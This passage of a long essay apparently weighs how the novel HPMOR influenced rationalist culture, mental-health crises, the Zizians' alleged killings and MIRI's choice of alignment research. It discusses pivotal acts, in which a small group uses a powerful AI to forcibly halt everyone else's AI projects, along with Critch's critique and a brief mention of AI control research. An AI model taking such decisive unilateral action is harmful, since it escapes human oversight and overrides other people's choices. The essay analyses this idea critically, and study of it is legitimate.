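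Taylor answered in her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), that she had taken psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar and had already believed that people at MIRI were behaving badly. She added that at least two former employees who had little to do with Vassar or Ziz had also become psychotic. Her job had required her to think about whether someone might cause a future AI to torture enormous numbers of people, and when she became psychotic, she imagined that she was creating hell. She very tentatively guessed that Soares and Yudkowsky had each contributed more to her illness than Vassar had, but thought the whole situation mattered more than any individual. She listed Yudkowsky's advice on how to organise one's mind and some of Alexander's fiction about hell among the things that people in the cluster had read.

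A commenter on Taylor's first post suggested that a sense of mission might have made people vulnerable because many in the community based their self-respect on the idea that they were good because they worked on alignment or effective altruism. If someone then persuaded them that this work was a sham, they might conclude that they were evil, which several of those who became ill had said about themselves. If this is right, the people who became ill should have depended on the mission for their self-respect more than their friends had, but nobody in the discussion had the information to check.

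### Brennan's explanation

In August 2025 the magazine Asterisk published Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, which tries to explain the whole pattern. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. Brennan belongs to the rationalist community and interviewed ten people connected with such groups, along with others who remembered the community's early days. The interviewees included Taylor and some of Brennan's former partners. These ties got Brennan unusually frank answers, but they also make it harder to know who was missing from the interviews.

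Brennan writes that the Sequences seem to promise readers that if they learn the art of thinking, they can solve their problems and join a small elite that shapes humanity's future. That attracts some people who want a trustworthy authority to perfect them and give them a part in a grand plan. Instead they find ordinary people with a few useful techniques. The promise appeals most to people with serious troubles, such as mental illness, unemployment or a family that has rejected them, and in the expensive San Francisco Bay Area they often have nowhere else to go. If a charismatic person or a close-knit group offers them what the wider community doesn't, they find it hard to turn down the offer and even harder to leave later.

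The community's ideals add to the danger. Rationalists admire people who act on their beliefs, even if they break conventions. They also distrust experts, sometimes with good reason, but a person who rejects the usual authorities may follow an odder one instead. As Taylor told Brennan, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." Someone who believes that AI may soon kill everybody, and who can't get a job preventing it, may join any project that seems to help. They may also spend months trying to repair their own personality, because their depression or lack of discipline seems to endanger the world.

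Brennan thinks that how people spend their days matters most at this stage. In the groups that went wrong, members' tense conversations about psychology and one another could last ten hours. One was about whether eating the last chip showed an intention to let down your comrades. At Leverage, researchers lived together, dated one another and relied on the organisation for meals and therapy. Its research teams kept their work secret, so the saner teams couldn't correct the others. Some researchers began using "demons" as a metaphor for harmful ideas that pass between minds, and eventually fought one another with occult rituals.

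Brennan gives fiction a small part in this, saying in one sentence that early rationalist writing, including the Sequences and HPMOR, emphasised "the lone hero, standing defiantly against an uncaring world". Most rationalists accept that real work on saving the world involves paperwork and small changes to computer code, but others want heroism as grand as the danger. Brennan writes that people at Leverage felt like some of the most important people who had ever lived. The lone-hero description fits many of Harry's speeches in HPMOR better than it fits the plot. Brennan doesn't compare HPMOR's readers with other people, so their account is an informed interpretation of the community's mood, not evidence that the novel caused anything.

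The best evidence in the article comes from two comparisons. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house, which aimed to recruit talented young people. He got himself out of bed by thinking that the *lightcone*, the entire future of the observable universe, depended on his learning to program. He was vulnerable, lived with fellow believers and felt a huge personal duty, yet he got better. He found his first programming job, and now earns a living as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities. But he says nobody can live like that forever, because "you burn out on it eventually".

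The other comparison is between teams within Leverage. Those with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal, while those that spent their time debugging one another became the most troubled, though people weren't assigned to teams at random. In both comparisons, people who believed their work was very important did better when they could judge their success by external results, such as whether a program ran.

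If Brennan is right, empirical alignment work has some built-in protection. Theorists have less because, although a colleague can check their proofs, they can't easily check whether a theorem will ever help make an AI safe. Rules against discussing research also keep them from hearing from some of the people who might have told them it won't. Soares had the same difficulty as a student when he designed an ideal society largely alone.

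Most of Brennan's advice follows from this. Brennan advises people to choose activities with some external measure of success, keep several groups of friends, and avoid getting their work, housing and therapy from the same source. They should distrust long, abstract arguments, especially ones that conclude they may hurt someone, and be careful about joining a demanding group if they have nowhere else to go. The wider community should stay friends with people in troubled groups without making them defend the group, be honest about how few people will get jobs in AI safety, and stop treating everyone else's life as pointless. Brennan also wants rationalists to consider talking more about things, such as murder, that you shouldn't do even when you have a really good argument for them.

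### The Zizians

The example of murder refers to the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists around Ziz LaSota, the blogger Alexander had mentioned. According to Taylor, they broke away from the community around CFAR because they thought it was corrupt. In 2019 police arrested several of them, who had come to a CFAR event in masks to hand out pamphlets against CFAR and MIRI. Reporters have since linked the group to six deaths.

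By late 2026 prosecutors had brought several cases, at different stages:

- LaSota faces a federal gun charge in Maryland and will represent herself, as Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported on 12 November. That case is about a gun and not about any of the deaths.
- Teresa Youngblut could face the death penalty if a jury convicts her of killing David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, after a traffic stop in Vermont in January 2025. The case had not reached trial when Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reported on a hearing in September, the first for more than a year. The judge set another for 23 November. Youngblut's lawyer had argued in July that there were reasons to doubt the police accounts of the shooting, according to Keays (2026), in *‘Substantial concerns’*.
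- Michelle Zajko faces two counts of first-degree murder over the shooting of her parents in Pennsylvania in 2022. Ramer, in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, a June 2026 story for the Associated Press, adds that the authorities don't believe she acted alone.

Prosecutors also accuse Maximilian Snyder of murdering Curtis Lind, a landlord who was the main witness in an earlier case against several Zizians. Brennan says Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. All of these are accusations, and no court has established the motives that people who knew the group suggest.

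Brennan and the interviewees are nonetheless sure that the Zizians were motivated by an unusual version of decision theory, under which you should always escalate when somebody threatens you. Such a rule has a reasonable basis, because people hesitate to threaten anyone who is known to fight back whatever the consequences. But if a fight harms you 100 times as much as giving in, the rule leaves you better off only if your reputation for fighting prevents more than 99 in every 100 threats. It won't deter people who have never heard of you, or whose jobs don't allow them to back down. Agent foundations researchers also study decision theory, and Brennan remarks that choosing the right one matters much more if you use it to make decisions, "not just to get a PhD in mathematics".

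The link to heroic responsibility is much looser. Brennan writes that the Zizians, like the researchers at Leverage, felt like heroes. Someone who knew the group said its beliefs gave members a story "in which they matter" and every action had great meaning, and that each of them could become obsessed with whether they were a bad person. These observations come from people around the group, and Brennan calls their own account speculative because the Zizians have no former members to interview. The account doesn't show that LaSota drew on Harry's speech or that the others took the idea from HPMOR. Even if they had all read the novel, that would prove little, because so many people in the community found LessWrong through it.

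### How many cases, among how many people

The legal cases described here involve four people. LessWrong's 2016 census had 3,083 respondents, and many members of the community would not have filled it in, so the four are fewer than one in 770 members. The six deaths all come from one group, so they are not six independent signs that something is wrong with the community. They show that a group with these ideas can become dangerous, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

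Taylor's count is harder to interpret. Including her own case, it is at least four stays in psychiatric hospitals, mostly between 2017 and 2019. Suppose, purely as an example, that 3 in every 1,000 young adults enter such a hospital each year. If the circle around MIRI and CFAR contained 150 people, the expected number of cases in three years would be 1.35, and chance alone would produce four or more only about one time in 20. If it contained 1,000 people, the expected number would be nine, and four would be unremarkable. Taylor points out that CFAR's circle had no clear boundary, because it invited different people to different events. Chance wouldn't explain why some of the cases were so similar. Several people feared that someone had planted a demon or something like it in their minds, which suggests that they had influenced one another or had learned to describe their distress in the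 same terms.

Brennan quotes an interviewee who suspects that rationalists aren't more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Abuse and even murder happen in all sorts of places, and journalists pay more attention when the people involved have an elaborate philosophy. Testing the interviewee's suspicion would require comparing the community with other young, clever, often lonely people living in expensive shared houses, such as the staff of new technology companies. Taylor herself says that start-ups in San Francisco regularly produce similar groups and symptoms.

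The people who came to harm also shared far more than a sense of duty. Various cases involved drugs, lost sleep, earlier mental illness, isolation from old friends, or getting both home and job from the same people. Each of these can do damage on its own, and they make one another worse. Somebody who stops sleeping becomes more frightened, and if everyone they know shares the fear, no one tells them to see a doctor. Heroic responsibility could still have contributed, by making people feel too important to rest or too guilty to leave. But none of these accounts includes a case of the ethos without the other causes, except perhaps Blume's, which turned out well.

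The sense of urgency can also be explained without the novel. It rose at MIRI in 2017 because people changed their minds about when advanced AI would arrive. One commenter, who otherwise thought Leverage had been much worse, said that MIRI's story about itself was more urgent than Leverage's for that reason. Anyone who accepts that AI could kill everybody within 15 years has reason to hurry.

Researchers' feeling that the job was uniquely theirs may have come partly from how small the field was. If only four people were working on alignment full time in 2014, as Yudkowsky reportedly said, each was doing a quarter of the work, and a fifth person would have had good reason to worry that nobody better placed would take over. In a field of 1,000 people, a researcher who becomes ill can take three months off without leaving much undone.

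## Which alignment problems were worked on, and why

MIRI had been working on the theory of alignment for about seven years when Yudkowsky published the first chapter of HPMOR, so the novel can't be the reason it chose theory. The book could still have brought in people who continued that work. But as its young readers reached working age, most of the field turned to experiments on real AI models, and MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research.

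### MIRI before and during the novel

Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. When Yudkowsky looked into the question properly, he decided he had been completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to what he called the Friendly AI problem. In 2004 he proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, an idea he had reached by argument alone, which holds that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

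MIRI spent most of its effort from about 2006 to 2012 on building communities, including the rationalist one, and HPMOR's first three years fall in this period. Agent foundations and helping other people start alignment research became its main work only in 2013, when more than half of the novel had been published. Its first research agenda followed in 2014, as MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) confirms.

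*MIRI posts its technical research agenda* reproduces the three questions that open the agenda. How can we build an agent that reliably pursues the goals we give it? How can we state beneficial goals formally? And how can we make sure the agent helps its programmers improve its design, given that the first version will contain mistakes? None of them mentions a particular kind of AI. MIRI wanted answers that would hold for any sufficiently capable agent, however it was built.

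### A problem for a whiteboard

A good example is the *tiling* problem, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. They chose the name because each agent has to produce another like itself, as identical tiles repeat across a floor.

Imagine a cautious AI that acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. Before switching the successor on, it must prove that doing so is safe. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor is useful precisely for finding actions that the first AI hasn't thought of. It needs a general argument:

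1. The successor will take an action only if the axioms prove that the action is safe.
2. Whatever the axioms prove is true.
3. Every action the successor takes will therefore be safe.

Most mathematicians would accept step 2 for axioms they trust, but the AI can't prove it. If it could, it could prove that "if the axioms prove 1 = 2, then 1 = 2". It can also prove that 1 is not 2, so it could conclude that the axioms never prove 1 = 2, which would mean they are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

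Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. Here T stands for the axioms, T ⊢ φ means "T proves φ", and □φ is the same claim expressed inside T. Löb's theorem is that if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ. The system can prove that its proof of a statement would be reliable only if it can already prove that statement. The AI can therefore trust its successor about a particular action only if its own axioms already prove that action safe, so it cannot establish in general that its successor is trustworthy.

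One way around this is to give the successor weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁. An AI that uses T₂ can trust a successor that uses T₁, which can trust one that uses T₀, and the sequence ends there. Starting at T₁₀₀ allows a hundred successors, each able to prove less than the one before. Researchers wanted a rule that an AI could pass on unchanged for as long as it kept improving itself.

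One person can work on this problem with a whiteboard and a logic textbook, without data, engineers or a large computer. A proof settles whether a proposed rule works, and a colleague can check it in an afternoon. Training a neural network in 2013 would not have shown whether such a rule exists. The problem would appeal to an olympiad medallist whether or not she had read any rationalist fiction.

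Researchers didn't have to do this work alone, though. MIRI's best-known result, *logical induction*, is a 2016 method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Five people wrote the paper, including Soares, Taylor and Andrew Critch.

### Secrecy, failure and the turn to policy

MIRI changed direction in 2017, when it announced that it was starting to run several research programmes at once because its view of the wider situation had changed (MIRI 2017). It had talked two years earlier about doing this when it could support a larger team. The new programme involved far more engineering than agent foundations did. In November 2018 MIRI appealed for software engineers and said it would keep its new results private unless it had a reason to publish them.

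MIRI was still a large part of a small field. *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018) calls it the largest group devoted purely to existential risk from AI, and describes its mathematics as work that academics were unlikely to produce. But MIRI was growing slowly. It aimed to add ten new researchers in 2018 and 2019, and had gained two when it reported on its progress in 2018.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the engineering programme had "at this point, largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They had been looking for a new way to build AI that didn't rely on gradient descent, the standard training method. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to reduce its errors, and it produces systems whose workings nobody designed. Soares and Yudkowsky had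 hoped for a kind of AI that people could understand, and so align, from the start.

MIRI was reporting the failure of the programme it had begun in 2017. People sometimes describe this as the failure of agent foundations, but MIRI went on supporting that work on a smaller scale. The distinction matters for the question about fiction because the 2017 programme needed a team and was a much more heroic undertaking than proving theorems about tiling. One small institute was trying, in secret and with a few engineers, to replace the method that the rest of the AI industry was using.

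MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans. In 2023 it chose new priorities, which it announced in January 2024. Its top priority was to persuade the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and public communication would serve that aim. Research would continue but would probably matter less. Yudkowsky and Soares now thought that people shouldn't try to align such AI until they had found a way to make humans more intelligent. One employee disagreed in a note to the announcement. They thought research was what MIRI did best and wanted it to hire more people to do experiments.

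During the fundraiser described in MIRI (2025), another employee gave their personal view that the agent foundations team had been a clear success in its time and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. They still considered the later research push the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing. Work on the tiling problem also continues. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, lists the problem separately, with an estimated one to ten people working on it, and names one researcher, Abram Demski.

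### The growth of experiments

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety had about 300 full-time staff in 2022 and 620 in September 2025. Only five of the organisations and research groups on its list existed when HPMOR ended in March 2015, and about four fifths were founded in 2020 or later. Anthropic, Redwood Research and the training programme MATS began in 2021.

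Adding up the groups that were still active in 2025 gives these totals for some of the main research areas:

| Research area | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Control (using a model safely even if it may be trying to cause harm) | 11 |
| Agent foundations | 8 |

Agent foundations accounts for just over 1% of the 620. Including four people at the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical group that Christiano founded, would bring the total to about 2%. The list also includes MIRI's technical team, with ten people and a closing date of 2024. A separate list of non-technical organisations includes MIRI as an advocacy group with five people.

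These figures are rough. The analysis counts all 40 of Anthropic's researchers as interpretability staff, although the company has several other safety teams, and it lists one organisation twice, with 10 people in one place and 40 in the other. Readers also pointed out that it counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It therefore misses many academics, including most of those in China. Adding them would probably make theory's share even smaller, unless most of them work on theory.

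Arb Research counted people by research programme and found a similar pattern using different definitions. It estimated that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on improving models' behaviour by adjusting their training, mostly at AI companies. It estimated no more than ten for each theoretical programme for which it gave a figure. Those estimates total between 14 and 73 people, probably with some counted twice, and there is no figure for agent foundations itself. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, but the gap is too wide to be explained by counting errors.

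*PSA*, a 2026 LessWrong post and the newest description of the field, disputes the impression that most of the AI safety community works directly on aligning superintelligence. It gives no totals and lists only a few exceptions: the Alignment Research Center, a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals. A commenter objected that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting those who improve current models and study how the models' training carries over to new situations. The post and the commenter could both be right about who is doing what, since the disagreement is mainly about whether lessons from today's models will apply to much more powerful ones.

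Theoretical work also declined more recently than the headcounts suggest. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, complains that many of the roughly 300 alignment researchers were doing abstract theory with little connection to real models, while OpenAI's team for aligning more capable systems had about seven people.

### Whom employers wanted

MATS pairs trainees with experienced researchers for ten weeks. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, about the sort of researchers the field needed. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), written mainly by Carson Jones and a contributor called yams, sorts researchers into three types:

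- *Connectors* develop new ideas that link theory with experiments, and choose what to work on by their own view of the whole problem.
- *Iterators* run experiments quickly, learn from the results and run more.
- *Amplifiers* know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

Turner is an example of a Connector, and Nanda is an example of an Iterator. Both credit HPMOR with part of their interest in the field, so the novel evidently influenced more than one type of researcher.

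Safety teams at the big AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators, because they had a long backlog of experiments. Groups with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators. Most of these groups had been founded by one Connector to pursue that person's ideas, and didn't need another. Organisations with between 10 and 30 staff were short of Amplifiers. Even funders of independent researchers preferred proposals on a few established lines of work to many speculative new ones. Many interviewees told MATS that they could use around 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

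MATS saw many applicants who wanted to be Connectors but little demand for them, and thought the field might be attracting too many. One interviewee complained of "idea guys" who "don't actually have very good ideas". Several employers had noticed that people with a strong vision of their own tended to be worse at compromising.

Heroic stories, or the community around them, could have produced this pattern by drawing in people who wanted to solve the whole problem themselves. The pattern is also likely in any young field where a grand theory brings prestige. MATS mentions that people seem to regard having a complete account of how AI could go wrong as high-status, and it didn't ask its applicants what they had read. The interviews are better evidence of what happened after people applied. If 100 visionaries apply and employers hire two of them along with 50 experimenters, the applicants'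 temperament has little effect on the work that gets done.

Asking existing organisations biases the results against Connectors. One reader compared it to asking a company how many chief executives it wants, since Connectors are most useful for starting something new. When MATS interviewed another 23 people in late 2025, employers still preferred Iterators, but most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experimental work.

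### Pivotal acts

In a *pivotal act*, a small group uses AI to take a decisive step that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips on which companies train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show how powerful the AI would need to be.

He argues that once one company can build very powerful AI, others will soon be able to, and eventually one of them will be careless. So you have to make your own AI safe and also stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. He didn't expect governments to stop them in time, which leaves the job to whoever first has a powerful AI that does what they ask.

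Someone who accepts this has reasons to choose different research problems. An AI built for one task doesn't need a complete understanding of human values, so learning how to keep a powerful system within a narrow job becomes more urgent. Theory also becomes more important, because the system would have to work the first time and be far more capable than any available for experiments. There is more reason for secrecy too, since publishing the method could help a rival build the same thing for a worse purpose. MIRI's work from 2017 to 2020 fits this pattern. A researcher who expected governments and many companies to make AI safer gradually would have had more reason to study the models those companies were about to release.

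Critch criticized the idea in 2022, mainly on the grounds that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. If a company intends to build an AI that can forcibly shut down everyone else's projects, outsiders who find out have good reason to race or sabotage it. Its staff also have reason to fear one another, because whoever controls the AI could overpower the rest. Critch thought people had confused the claim that the world needs a decisive change with the claim that one team must make it. Several institutions could make it together, for instance if researchers publicly demonstrated a danger and governments then regulated it. He later called this a *pivotal process*.

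Defenders replied that the term covers any action large enough to settle the matter, including one by a government, and that they talked about small groups only because the alternatives looked hopeless. Soares pointed out that governments didn't stop experiments that make viruses more dangerous even after COVID-19 killed millions of people. He doubted that an accident with AI would be enough of a warning either.

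I think Critch's argument about trust is the stronger of the two, because even if governments are as slow as Soares thinks, a dangerous plan doesn't become safe just because the alternative is hopeless. But Soares had a point that a warning may achieve little, and Critch's process depends on somebody acting on one.

Heroic responsibility could most plausibly have influenced the choice of problems through its low opinion of institutions. Harry's cynical Slytherin voice predicts that other people will never help with anything important, and the case for a pivotal act by a small group depends on a similar premise. But Yudkowsky's early plan for an AI that would take over the world, which Wei Dai criticised, came before the novel. The most likely explanation for the resemblance is that Yudkowsky came up with both.

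MIRI's leaders also changed their minds in response to new evidence. They had put more hope in a technical answer than in an international agreement, but in 2023 officials and the public took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. At a US Senate forum that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. Under the agreement MIRI now wants, many governments would make a decisive change, which is much closer to Critch's proposal than to a small group using a secret machine to make one.

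### Researchers who don't stack

In early 2023 Soares said that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. Instead, he said, each talented newcomer with a vision of their own sets off in a new direction. If true, this would justify a good deal of solitary work. He thought that Yudkowsky and Christiano added nothing to each other's research programmes, and that John Wentworth's arrival hadn't really speeded up either of them. In his view, assistants might make a visionary twice as fast, but not much more. Soares had tried several ways of getting leading researchers to combine their efforts, and had failed.

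He illustrated the danger with a simple model in which every visionary's approach works but takes 30 years. Recruiting more visionaries then saves no time, because the answer still arrives 30 years after the first visionary started.

The result is less bleak if approaches differ in length, as Soares acknowledged. If each is equally likely to take any length of time from 20 to 60 years, and nobody can tell in advance how long it will take, then the expected wait for the first success is 20 + 40/(n + 1) years with n people working independently from the same date. That is 40 years for one person, 24 for nine and 21 for 39, so most of the time saved comes from the first few extra visionaries.

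Some readers thought that spreading out was sensible for a young field, and that people would move to the best approaches once these became clear. Another said that alignment was not unusual, because large projects never speed up in proportion to their staff. One commenter agreed that the subject was partly to blame but also blamed the rationalist community's culture, in which people enjoy reinventing an idea in their own terms and win more approval on LessWrong for doing so. An academic who ignored earlier work in this way, the commenter said, would struggle to publish. The same commenter thought that alignment researchers could have understood some things years sooner if they had built on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work.

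Soares's conclusion that alignment researchers don't stack follows partly from his definition. He was talking about people who can lead research in a promising new direction, and he set aside "incremental work that has little chance of changing the strategic landscape". That excludes most people who build on someone else's approach, since he would call most of their work incremental. The MATS interviews suggest that experimenters can combine their efforts quite well. One contributor thought each of the research programmes involved could probably absorb more than a hundred Iterators, given enough managers and money.

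Soares's observation is probably accurate about people who invent whole research programmes, but much less accurate about alignment research in general. It doesn't show that these people avoid collaboration because they see themselves as heroes. Founders of new theories often work separately in other subjects too, and Soares saw this as normal and healthy, but also as a reason to worry.

### Rival explanations and the dates

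Yudkowsky's own taste best explains why MIRI began with theory, since his taste was already guiding the institute's work years before HPMOR. By the time the novel's early readers joined, the institute had decided what sort of problem to work on.

The lack of good models to study explains much of why other researchers chose the problems they did. OpenAI released its first GPT language model in 2018 and the far more capable GPT-3 in 2020. Before then, researchers who wanted to know whether an AI would deceive people had to make do with programs that played games or labelled pictures. Some experiments were possible, as Christiano and his colleagues showed in 2017 with the robot's backflip, but most of the organisations now doing empirical work appeared only after 2020. A commenter on *PSA* adds that theorists had expected powerful AI to require a deep understanding of intelligence, which might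 also have shown how to steer it. Companies then built it mostly with more computing power, more data and much trial and error, and it became hard to see where an abstract theory of agents would fit.

This explanation works less well for MIRI. If its researchers had done theory only because they had no models to study, they should have turned to experiments once the models arrived. Instead, after their own programme failed in 2020, the institute eventually put most of its effort into policy. MIRI did steer some people towards experiments by helping to set up a shared office for groups including Redwood Research, and by often encouraging researchers and engineers to apply to Redwood.

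MIRI scaled back its main research programme when it was richer than ever, so a shortage of funds can't have been the reason. In April 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million, its largest grant to the institute until then, and was covering about 60% of its planned budget for 2020 and 2021, according to Longterm Wiki. Eight months later Soares reported that the main programme had largely failed. In 2021 MIRI's income reached $25.6 million, partly thanks to a gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum. Funders did help decide how much of each kind of research was done. AI companies pay for most of the work on adjusting models' training, which also improves their products, and nobody has a comparable commercial reason to employ logicians.

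The remaining possibility is that alignment really does require theory. Soares argued in 2022 that an AI's abilities may suddenly carry over to almost every kind of task, while the good behaviour it learned in training does not. Tests on weaker systems could then look reassuring until they stopped being relevant. A commenter on *PSA* argued that theory without experiments is very hard and has a poor record, but that experimenting on a superintelligence means first building the thing that might kill everyone.

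The commenters tried to settle this from the history of science. One claimed that nearly every science since the 18th century had grown out of informed trial and error. Another answered with general relativity. Einstein developed the theory from a principle he proposed in 1907 and published it in 1915, and it predicted gravitational waves that nobody detected until 2015. The case closest to AI was the nuclear reactor. Before anyone had started a self-sustaining chain reaction, physicists knew that it would grow exponentially once each fission caused, on average, more than one other, and that they shouldn't cross that threshold carelessly. But they couldn't calculate from first principles how much uranium they would need to reach it, or how pure their materials had to be, so they built test piles and measured.

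Alignment researchers have nothing as exact as the physicists' threshold. That is a reason to want more theory, but it is also why many of them don't expect theory alone to solve the problem. The belief that the problem demands theory can't explain why the field as a whole moved away from theory after 2020, because the argument for it hadn't changed. It does explain MIRI's behaviour, because people who think experiments on today's models will mislead them, and who have lost hope in their own theories, have little reason to do research and a strong reason to ask governments for more time.

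Judging by the dates, HPMOR played a much smaller role. Open Philanthropy's typical respondent was about 20 when the novel ended, and readers of that age were looking for jobs in the late 2010s and early 2020s. If they had entered the field with a strong preference for solitary theory, its share of the work should have risen or held steady in those years, but it fell to a few per cent. These readers may have slowed the fall, but nobody knows how quickly experimental work would have taken over without them.

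The novel had its best chance to influence which problems were worked on between 2013 and 2017, when MIRI was hiring mathematicians for agent foundations, readers such as Bárász were arriving, and the field was tiny. Even two extra theorists would have noticeably enlarged it, but they would have worked on an agenda that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had already chosen. Before the decade ended, MIRI was putting most of its effort into something else.
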